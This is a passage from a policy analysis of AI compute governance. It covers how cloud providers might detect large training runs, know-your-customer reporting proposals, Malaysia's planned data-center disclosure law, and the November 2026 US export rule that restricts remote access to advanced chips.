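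How well the classifiers would work in practice is less clear. Nobody has tested them on a cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that was spread over several chips. This suggests that larger runs may be easier to spot, because their chips have to communicate. Gargiulo and Kulp studied one chip. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and their method detects a rhythm that training produces, so other machinery with a similar cycle also triggers it.

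False alarms are another problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. A provider that ran it on 10,000 ordinary jobs would get about 300 false alarms, probably far more than the number of large training runs it hosts. If the provider first used its billing records to exclude customers with too few chips for a large training run, it might have only a few dozen jobs to classify and could check each alarm by hand.

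The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike, and that developers increasingly make models more capable by using more compute at inference. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model spends much of the run generating answers and updates its parameters in between. A government that monitored only training could miss a growing share of the compute that makes models more capable.

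### Purpose and small jobs

A provider cannot tell what a model is for from any of these signals, and might learn more from the customer's name. A company training a model to write advertisements and a military laboratory training one to plan missile strikes could use the same number of chips for the same number of days, with the same traffic and power draw.

To learn more about a workload, someone would have to examine the code or the training data. Heim and colleagues say that providers currently have no other way to verify such details. They give the example of the October 2023 executive order, which had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider can't tell from power use whether a model is being trained on DNA sequences or English text.

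The compute threshold for those biological models was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. At 40 percent utilization, 33 H100s can perform that many operations in 90 days. Sastry and colleagues also say that specialized military AI could pose major risks with little compute, and conclude that governments need other tools for it. Seferis and Fist raise the problem of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers have cheaply removed the safety training from such models, and such a small job would look like thousands of others to a provider.

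Lowering the threshold to catch small jobs would cover many more ordinary customers, most of them harmless. But a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,500 H100s today would take about 11,000 in a year. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) therefore proposes that the government regularly reassess the threshold with industry.

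### Work spread over several providers

A provider can observe only the workloads on its own machines. If a developer trains a model partly with one provider and partly with another, each may see a job too small to report. Analysts call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the reporting limit. The developer can train with one provider and then move the partly trained model to the other, or use both at once, with the clusters exchanging updates.

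Splitting a workload among one company's data centers does little to hide it, because the company can add up its own records. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold also makes it impractical to split work among separate companies. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each, and few providers have that much capacity. But this argument works only for runs far above the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer can split a run of 2 × 10^26 among just three providers and stay below it with each.

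Seferis and Fist propose looking for split runs. Providers would report every job above a much lower level, such as 10^24 operations (about 325 H100s running for 90 days), to each other or to a central body. The central body would add up the operations in a customer's jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. It would flag the customer if the total or the rate of computing was too high.

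The limit on speed is meant to discourage developers from training slowly to avoid being flagged. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months training a model, because it would be out of date by the time it was finished. They would set the limit so that training a frontier model without exceeding it takes at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilization. A developer that stayed below this rate could avoid the flag but would fall far behind its competitors.

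Seferis and Fist reason through possible cases and have not tested the method on real or simulated records. They acknowledge that it would no longer connect the jobs if clusters training a model together exchanged almost no data. Such clusters normally have to exchange enormous amounts, which is easy to notice, but newer methods need much less. In small experiments using four groups of eight chips, researchers reduced the traffic about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still stand out in a very large run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a less confident assessment. It concludes that these methods make parallel splitting much more feasible, although it is unclear how many developers would try it, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up.

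### Encryption and whole-building leases

Some cloud services prevent even the provider from reading a customer's code and data. In "confidential computing", the chip keeps both inside a protected area while it works on them, and only the customer decides who can see them. Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature, and cloud companies increasingly offer it.

Under confidential computing, a provider can still count chips and hours, measure power use and see how much data moves between machines, so the technique does little to hide a large training run. It mainly blocks access to the content of the workload, which providers rarely look at anyway. A warrant or a section 702 directive might oblige the provider to cooperate, but it would have nothing readable to hand over. Heim and colleagues count this as an advantage, because foreign customers might trust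 American providers more if the US government couldn't force those providers to reveal their customers' trade secrets.

The same technology could give governments information they can't get now. The protected area can issue a signed statement about the job inside it without revealing anything else. For example, the statement can confirm that the customer used a particular dataset or ran a particular safety test. According to Heim and colleagues, developers have yet to prove these techniques in commercial use.

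A provider can observe much less when a customer leases an entire building. The provider is then a landlord that supplies space, power and cooling, while the customer runs the machines. The landlord knows how much electricity the building uses and perhaps how much data enters and leaves it, but it doesn't bill by the chip-hour and may not even know which chips are inside. Even if section 702 covers such landlords, they can pass on only what they know.

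Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, who controls only its own programs, and a hardware operator, who controls all the software and could feed the monitor false readings. Their results hold for an operator only if the chips protect the readings from tampering, and engineers have yet to build that protection. A cloud customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may also be able to falsify readings, since it could control the software that takes them.

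Other researchers look for evidence that the operator can't alter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines how long certain operations take, which can show that a chip is busy even if nobody trusts the chip or the machine around it. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for a meter outside the operator's control, which an inspector could attach to the building's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe gives more detail but has to be next to the chip, so inspectors would need to enter the building and probably stay there.

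Even without a lease, a provider's reports are hard to trust if the provider and the developer belong to the same company or have close financial ties. For example, a Chinese cloud company in Virginia that trained models for its parent would be reporting on its own corporate group. Heim and colleagues warn that both the provider and the developer would benefit from false reports in such cases, and suggest whistleblower protections and extra outside checks.

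### Comparing customer records across providers

To detect runs split across providers, the providers have to combine their records, but they don't want competitors to see their customer lists, and antitrust law may stop them from sharing them. Heim and Egan propose a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Two providers could each enter a list of customers close to the reporting threshold, and the method would show them which customers appear on both lists without revealing the others.

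Nobody appears to have tried this with compute customers. Seferis and Fist describe sharing information about large jobs as "only partially implemented". They think the main obstacles are political and legal, because the countries involved would have to agree on a common procedure.

The closest example comes from network security. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a version of private set intersection for many participants, intended for a program that links 106 Canadian research and education institutions. Attackers often target several institutions at once, so an internet address that appears in many of their logs is suspicious. The method identifies addresses that appear in at least a certain number of logs and keeps the others private. Cloud providers could use it to find customers that rent from several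 of them.

Companies are harder to match than internet addresses. The method finds only identical entries, so it would miss a developer that rented through a different subsidiary at each provider. To catch this, providers would first have to trace every large customer to its ultimate owner and record that owner in the same way. Although the cryptography protects the customer lists, the result still depends on account data, which is the information customers can most easily fake.

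A government could also collect the reports and compare them itself, as Seferis and Fist's central body would. This wouldn't require cryptography, and the government could use intelligence about who owns which company. But its totals would include only the providers that report to it, so a developer could keep some of its work out of the totals by renting compute abroad.

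## Rules that make cloud providers identify customers and report them

To add up a customer's compute across providers, a government must first make the providers report it. No American rule in force in December 2026 requires domestic cloud providers to tell the government who rents their AI chips. Presidents Trump and Biden both ordered the Commerce Department to write rules on identifying cloud customers, but Commerce has published only a proposal, and Trump has since revoked the order behind the proposal's AI provisions. Premise 3 therefore fails for domestic cloud, though the government could change that.

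A reporting rule can ask for three kinds of information:

- Who the customer is. The provider has to ask for this, but it can check the answers against company registers and identity documents.
- How much compute the customer uses. The provider already knows this from billing.
- What the customer does with the compute. The provider can ask, and technical signals can help it tell training from other work, but it can't confirm what a model is for.

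If a cloud provider only keeps customer information on file, officials have to know which customer to ask about before they can get it.

### Two executive orders and a proposed rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which addressed hacking, on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers to get an American internet address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number, along with the time and internet address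 of each login.

The order also let Commerce impose "special measures", which required providers to close or limit accounts. Commerce could impose them if it found that a foreign customer or reseller had a pattern of involvement in hacking. It could also impose them on customers from a country where many people used American cloud services for hacking.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 extended this to AI. It directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring providers to report any foreign customer that used their service to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help hackers. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. American providers would also have to make foreign companies that resell their computing capacity report such training and verify their own customers.

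Until Commerce worked out which models were capable enough to matter, the order used two technical conditions. The model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, and the training had to run on a cluster, housed in one data center, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Leaving sparsity aside, reaching that peak takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or 50,500 with 8-bit numbers. A developer using 32,500 H100s for 90 days could therefore pass 10^26 operations on a cluster too small to meet the second condition.

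Heim and Egan objected that, because the order defined these models by their usefulness for hacking, a later update could leave out models that were dangerous in other ways. They asked Commerce to include those models explicitly.

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on January 29. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the rule's identity checks to those banks have carried out for many years. A provider would have to report a transaction once it knew the transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a model of the relevant kind. The proposal left the technical conditions to be decided later, so that Commerce could update them as AI developed.

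| Duty on American providers | Order behind it | What officials would get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers and keep records | 13984 | Customer files, on request | Order apparently still in force, rule only proposed |
| Close or limit accounts linked to hacking | 13984 | Nothing, since this is a restriction | Order apparently still in force, rule only proposed |
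| Report foreign customers that train large models | 14110 | The customer's identity and the existence of the run | Order revoked, rule only proposed |
| Make foreign resellers report the same | 14110 | The same, passed on by the American provider | Order revoked, rule only proposed |
| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | 14110 | Customer files held by the reseller | Order revoked, rule only proposed |

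Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn or finalized the proposed rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Another database, Digital Policy Alert, has listed it as "processing consultation" since the comment period closed on April 29, 2024.

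Commerce could still finish the identity checks, because they are based on the 2021 order. It would probably need a new order from the president to require the training reports. The legal basis for the reseller checks is less clear, but Commerce could argue that the 2021 order covers a reseller's customers because it mentions "sub-lessees".

The identity checks alone would do little to help governments monitor AI. An official who already suspected a company could find out whether it rented from Amazon and which IP addresses it logged in from. But providers would not have to report it when an unfamiliar foreign company rented 30,000 chips.

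The identity checks might leave gaps in customer records, because the proposal would let a provider apply for an exemption if it followed approved practices for preventing abuse of its service. The exemption makes some sense for stopping hacking but less for monitoring compute use, because a provider can have excellent security and still not know who owns its largest customer.

Critics doubted that the checks would work against hackers either. Some commenters on an early version of the rule in 2021 said that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had declared an emergency over hacking in 2015 and had still published little about the threat or how the rule would reduce it. These objections are weaker for large training runs. A hacker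 can rent a small server with a stolen credit card, but someone spending $350 million has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff and will find it much harder to hide their identity.

### The Egan and Heim scheme

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who also wrote the comment to Commerce, set out a more complete reporting system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The system would ignore most cloud customers and look closely at the few that rent enough compute to train a leading model.

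1. Commerce sets a threshold in training operations and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim first suggested the compute used for models like GPT-4, and two months later endorsed 10^26 operations.
2. Each provider converts its customers' chip-hours into operations and keeps a running total. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50 percent of the threshold and another at 80 percent.
3. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider establishes who it is. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. It also gives the birth date, nationality and home address of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider checks all this against government registers. If the checks are not complete when the customer reaches the threshold, the provider cuts off access.
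4. The customer says in general terms what the compute is for. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit, such as training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
5. The provider compares the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Warning signs include a place on a US blacklist, directors with ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and large flows of data to or from such a country. The provider reports customers that match the profile and keeps records on the rest.
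6. Commerce can order the provider to pause or stop the service if a customer breaks the rules. For customers on the Entity List, the provider would need a license before supplying compute above the threshold.

At the $5 per chip-hour used earlier, the first warning would come after the customer had spent about $175 million and the second after $280 million. But Egan and Heim expect providers to start the checks much sooner, because customers this large order their chips in advance. They also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less than the threshold and the rest use far more.

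The running total overstates the size of models because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim note that total compute use can be two to four times what the final run needs, so a company could reach 10^26 operations without training any model that large. This error seems tolerable because the result is an identity check on a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute.

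Under step 5, the government learns only about customers that match the profile, so a Chinese developer that hid its ownership well enough would appear in the provider's files as an ordinary Singaporean company and go unreported. Reporting every customer above the threshold would be safer for monitoring, and it would take little effort because there are so few of them.

Egan and Heim hoped that a US law on company ownership would make hidden owners easier to find. From January 2024, most companies registered in the United States were to tell the Treasury who ultimately controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese developer no longer has to file. A cloud provider can still ask the subsidiary who owns it, but has lost one way of checking the answer. Egan and Heim also suggest that the government do some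 spot checks itself, since there would be so few customers to investigate.

Providers would also need a reason to comply. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim want substantial penalties from the start, and suggest rewards for employees who report violations. A cloud provider has an even stronger motive than a bank to ignore violations, since a single customer above the threshold may be worth several hundred million dollars.

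A high threshold leaves the government with no information about smaller customers. In their comment to Commerce, Heim and Egan therefore proposed that providers also report the total compute contracted to each region every six months. They thought a sudden rise in small rentals from China could mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or that they were sending small jobs to American data centers to free their own chips for training. The totals would be easy to collect, because providers probably track regional sales anyway. Competitors would not see the figures, because each provider would send them only to the government.

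However, the totals depend on where customers say they are. If a Chinese company rents through a Singapore subsidiary, its compute counts toward Singapore. Heim and Egan note that Singapore accounted for a surprising 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023. Officials would ask questions about a figure like that, but they couldn't tell from it who owned the chips.

### Reports in exchange for a chip license

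BIS has also obtained some customer reporting through export licensing. Under its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, it considers applications to sell these chips to China or Macau case by case, but only if the exporter supplies certain information, including details about people who will use the chips remotely.

To sell H200s to a Shanghai data center that rents out computing power, an American exporter must give BIS a description of the data center's customer checks. It must also list any intended remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there. It must confirm that no military or blacklisted user will get remote access, and verify that the data center won't pass the parameters of models trained on the chips to users the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. BIS can refuse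 the license if any of this information is missing or unsatisfactory.

BIS can use export licensing to find out who intends to rent H200s in Shanghai, but it has no comparable rule for H200s in Virginia, because no export license is needed there.

The lists are also less informative than a domestic provider's records could be. They name intended users before the chips ship, and they don't have to include how much compute each user will get. The information comes from the Chinese data center and reaches BIS through an exporter that wants the sale. BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's statements, but it can't subpoena a data center in Shanghai as it could one in Virginia. It would rely mainly on the threat of refusing the next license, which matters only if the data center wants more American chips.

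In November 2026 BIS extended this approach to companies that sell advanced chips to data centers in other countries.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to monitor data centers on its territory, partly because of American pressure over chips reaching China. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they import. The government also wants to know where each data center is and who operates it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved projects have begun operating.

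These are still plans. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expects to introduce a data center bill in Parliament in 2027, and the disclosure will cover only GPUs under US export controls.

Malaysia's immediate concern is smuggling. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then shipped them abroad. Comparing chip imports with electricity use could expose this, since a building that has supposedly received 10,000 chips should draw a lot of power. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power data can't show how many chips a site has. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, though their actual draw can differ. At rated power, seven megawatts could supply either 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, before counting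 cooling and other equipment, and the B200s would provide about 60 percent more compute as measured by TPP. Inspectors would have to count the chips on site to be sure of the number.

None of this shows Malaysia who is using the chips. The Straits Times reports that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centers' customers in China. An analyst told the paper that operators had never had to disclose their customers, that most had signed confidentiality agreements, and that those who only rent out space may not know who uses the machines. Johari said the ministry would collect customer information under the new requirements.

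Even with that information, Malaysia might not object to what it found. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari discusses Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which faced allegations that it may have channeled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company bought the GPUs for its own data centers. Megaspeed says it takes US export rules extremely seriously. Malaysian agencies were checking the case by late November.

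Johari also said that American authorities could ask Malaysia to confirm information about its data centers. The US government might therefore learn about chips in Malaysia without legal power over the data centers, as long as Malaysia cooperates. This slightly weakens the case for keeping the work in the United States, because the two governments could share the information they collect.

### What the checks would have found at Shenzhen University

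In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing a Chinese public tender, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an account with Amazon's cloud service to use restricted Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project. The university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. US export rules did not forbid this kind of rental.

At $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 pays for 5,600 chip-hours, or about a month on one server with eight H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the chips would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in that time, or 1/12,500 of the 10^26 threshold.

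| Check | Would it have applied? | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers (2024 proposal) | Yes, at any size | Yunda's name, in Amazon's files |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers (2024 proposal) | Yes, if Yunda counted as a reseller | The university's name, in Yunda's files |
| Reports of large training runs (2024 proposal) | No | Nothing |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | No | Nothing |
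| Heim and Egan's regional totals | Yes | 5,600 more chip-hours for China |

Only the reseller checks would have identified the university, and they depend on the intermediary's cooperation. Yunda would have had to ask its customer for proof of identity, keep an honest record and give it to Amazon or the US government on request. As a Chinese company, Yunda would have had little to fear from an American court, though Amazon could have closed its account.

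It is also unclear what anyone would have done with the university's name. Amazon would have had no legal reason to turn the university away unless it was on a blacklist. The reporters found the name without Amazon's help, because the university had published it in a tender document.

Missing a single purchase of this size hardly matters, and a threshold set for large training runs is supposed to miss it. An intermediary that bought compute for thousands of customers would be more worrying. Amazon would see one large account and could not easily tell whether it served thousands of universities or one military laboratory. Egan and Heim's scheme would cover such an account once its total passed the threshold, and would have the provider look into the companies that rent from its customer. The November 2026 BIS rule also counts access through an intermediary, as the National Law Review notes,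 but it concerns data centers abroad and much larger amounts of compute.

### Whether identity checks are surveillance

Opponents of customer checks have raised concerns about surveillance since the first order. In January 2021, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to "monitor and track users". i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposed rule would harm internet users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive information. ITIF thought the rule would at least make it look as though the US government was interfering with foreign users of American cloud services.

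Egan and Heim reply that a provider can run their scheme using identity and billing records, without seeing a customer's code or data. They are right on this narrow point. None of the American rules or proposals described here would require providers to read what customers store or compute.

The checks would collect more than customers' identities. The 2021 order calls for a record of when and from where each foreign customer logs in. Egan and Heim's list also includes the purpose of the work, patterns of use, internet addresses, flows of data between countries, and the home addresses of a company's owners. This information can be sensitive even if nobody reads the customer's content. For example, a file with their name and login times could get someone arrested for anonymously running a website critical of their government from an American server, even though the site's content is already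 public.

A better defense of Egan and Heim's scheme is that it would apply to very few customers. Almost all of them would be companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars and already give their banks much of the same information. That defense doesn't work for the 2024 proposal, whose identity checks would cover foreign customers of any size, including a person who rents one small server for a few dollars a month. Americans would be affected too, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

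Keeping customers' content out of the reports is also harder if the government wants to know what a model is for. Egan and Heim hope researchers will find ways to verify a customer's stated purpose without compromising privacy. Until then, officials who suspect that a customer is training a model for missile design can accept its stated purpose, cut off its access on suspicion alone, or demand to see its code and data.

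## Licensing rules that restrict remote access to AI chips

A license requirement stops a transaction until the government approves it, so it can block a rental that a reporting rule would only record. US officials and lawmakers have tried to impose license requirements on AI compute in three main forms, and only the most recent is in force.

| Measure | What would need a license | Does it cover chips inside the United States? | Status in December 2026 |
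|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Shipping advanced chips abroad, and sending the largest private AI models abroad | Only when a large model trained on them leaves the country | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Whatever remote access BIS chose to license | Yes | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Supplying or using chips in foreign data centers that rent enough compute to Chinese and certain other companies | No | In force |

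### The AI Diffusion Rule

At the start of 2025, exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China, to most of the Middle East, or to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. On January 15, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the requirement to the whole world. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's, and to some weaker ones.

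Under the rule's exceptions, companies from 18 "Tier 1" countries, mostly close allies, could get chips with few restrictions. The National Law Review notes that a customer elsewhere could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large data center operators could apply for standing permission to import more, but quotas limited where they could put their computing power.

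The rule mainly governed where chips went, but it could also have affected chip rentals. It controlled the export of the parameters of any private model trained with at least 10^26 operations. If a Chinese company had trained such a model on rented chips in Virginia, downloading it to Shanghai would have been an export. The company could have avoided the control by publishing the model or keeping its training below the threshold. Other US export rules don't cover rentals inside the United States in this way.

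Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement that BIS issued at the same time. In the statement, BIS warned that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag, wherever the provider was, because the models might be used for weapons programs or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List. The statement did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals.

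BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, but kept the worldwide scope of its "foreign direct product" rule for advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but that rule puts the chips under American export law because their makers depend on American technology. Without it, BIS would have much less control over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

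### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's rules, gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which customers, chips and amounts of compute were covered, so the bill would not ban any rental by itself. Those rules could apply to chips that have never left the United States, such as a chip in Virginia.

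The Senate has a narrower version, S. 3519, which covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The House text would let BIS regulate other cloud services as well.

The argument for the Senate's approach is that renting a whole server comes closest to owning the chips. The customer can run anything on it, and the provider knows exactly how many chips the customer has. Limiting the law to IaaS would also avoid requiring licenses for ordinary software. Someone in Shanghai who asks an American chatbot for a recipe is using AI chips remotely, and so is a Chinese retailer whose accounting program runs on an American server.

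The drawback, as IAPS pointed out, is that a company could train the same model on a managed platform. A definition based on what customers can do with the chips, such as training a model or running their own, would close this gap without covering every chatbot user. BIS could adopt such a definition under the House text, but Congress would have to trust it to do so.

The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

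### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

BIS released its remote-access rule on November 15, 2026. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the supplier knows they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or is about to provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from covered countries. The covered countries are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. A company is from a covered country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

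Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, so converting it into hardware takes one division:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 334 B200s

The H100s would fill 95 standard servers of eight chips each. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, they could perform about 10^25 training operations in a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds):

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

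That is about a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the 2023 executive order. Renting the chips for the year at $5 per chip-hour would cost about $33 million, so the rule applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's reporting scheme does. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would have reached almost seven times the threshold if the chips were B200s.

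WilmerHale calls the threshold of 758 H100s notably low. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year without a license. BIS's 2025 guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt at their rated power, excluding cooling and other equipment.

The threshold measures capacity rather than the amount of computing a customer does. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for three years would stay just below the threshold and could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. A company that rented 5,000 for a week would far exceed it but could perform only about 1.2 × 10^24. Capacity is easier for a supplier to check in advance because it can be read from the contract, but it is a poor guide to how large a model the customer can train.

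Crossing the threshold also affects the data center's other customers, because the license requirement depends on what kind of data center receives the chips. Once a data center in Johor rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, a supplier that knows this apparently needs a license to send the data center additional advanced chips, even if the new ones are for a Malaysian hospital.

The operator may also need a license, because BIS counts the new rental as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in importing them.

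### Linked data centers and customers' customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share work and copy data as if they were one facility, and the link can be purely digital. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company would together supply 14.2 million TPP, so a license would be necessary.

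According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator has to combine the TPP of several customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from one data center, each would have 1.6 million TPP, and together they would have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would combine them, and might then turn away small customers that pose no concern individually.

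The opposite problem arises when one customer uses several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,500. Each operator would be below the threshold, and the rule does not provide for a central body, like the one Seferis and Fist propose, to add up the records.

To show that it did not know of a prohibited rental, a chip supplier has to find out from the data center how it checks its customers and whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt, it has to apply for a license or give up the sale. This reverses the incentive under BIS's 2009 opinion, which let a provider avoid trouble by not asking who its customers were.

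The checks may also have to cover the customer's own clients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble as covering a data center whose customer is not from a covered country but trains AI models for a company that is. The quoted passage also covers customers that help with such training or provide models to such a company. A Singaporean firm that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese client could therefore put the data center above the threshold.

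The rule's reference to "providing" models could extend it well beyond rented servers. A company that runs a finished model in Malaysia and sells access to Chinese businesses might be providing a model to them, depending on how BIS interprets the phrase. The BIS rule may thus cover services that the Senate bill would leave out. Data centers would also need to ask customers about their own clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some data centers to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

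A dishonest intermediary can still lie. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) cites Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of channeling chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. A supplier that checked only company registers would have taken Megaspeed for an ordinary Singaporean customer.

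### Licenses for new and existing rentals

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. It expects about a hundred more applications a year and has given no factors for deciding them, according to ChinaTalk. The same rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. For these licenses, by contrast, BIS has said it will consider the effect on national security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

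Recent decisions provide some evidence of how BIS might use its discretion. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. According to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk cites, BIS returned all the applications without action. Those applications were for very large sales, so they are weak evidence of how BIS would treat a request to rent 1,000 chips. ChinaTalk also notes that BIS has become much slower at processing licenses, and a long delay can be as bad as a refusal for a company that needs compute this quarter.

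Data centers that were already renting a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. If BIS takes four months to decide, even an operator that applied on the first day will miss the deadline.

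The legal basis for this part of the rule is unclear. The rest of the rule applies when someone ships a chip or changes its use, but an operator that continues an old rental does neither. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. A data center that misses the deadline "may face future export restrictions". In practice this is a threat to cut off its supply of new chips, which will worry an operator less if it has no plans to expand. The rule does not define "significant volume", although BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP.

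### The exception for recommender systems

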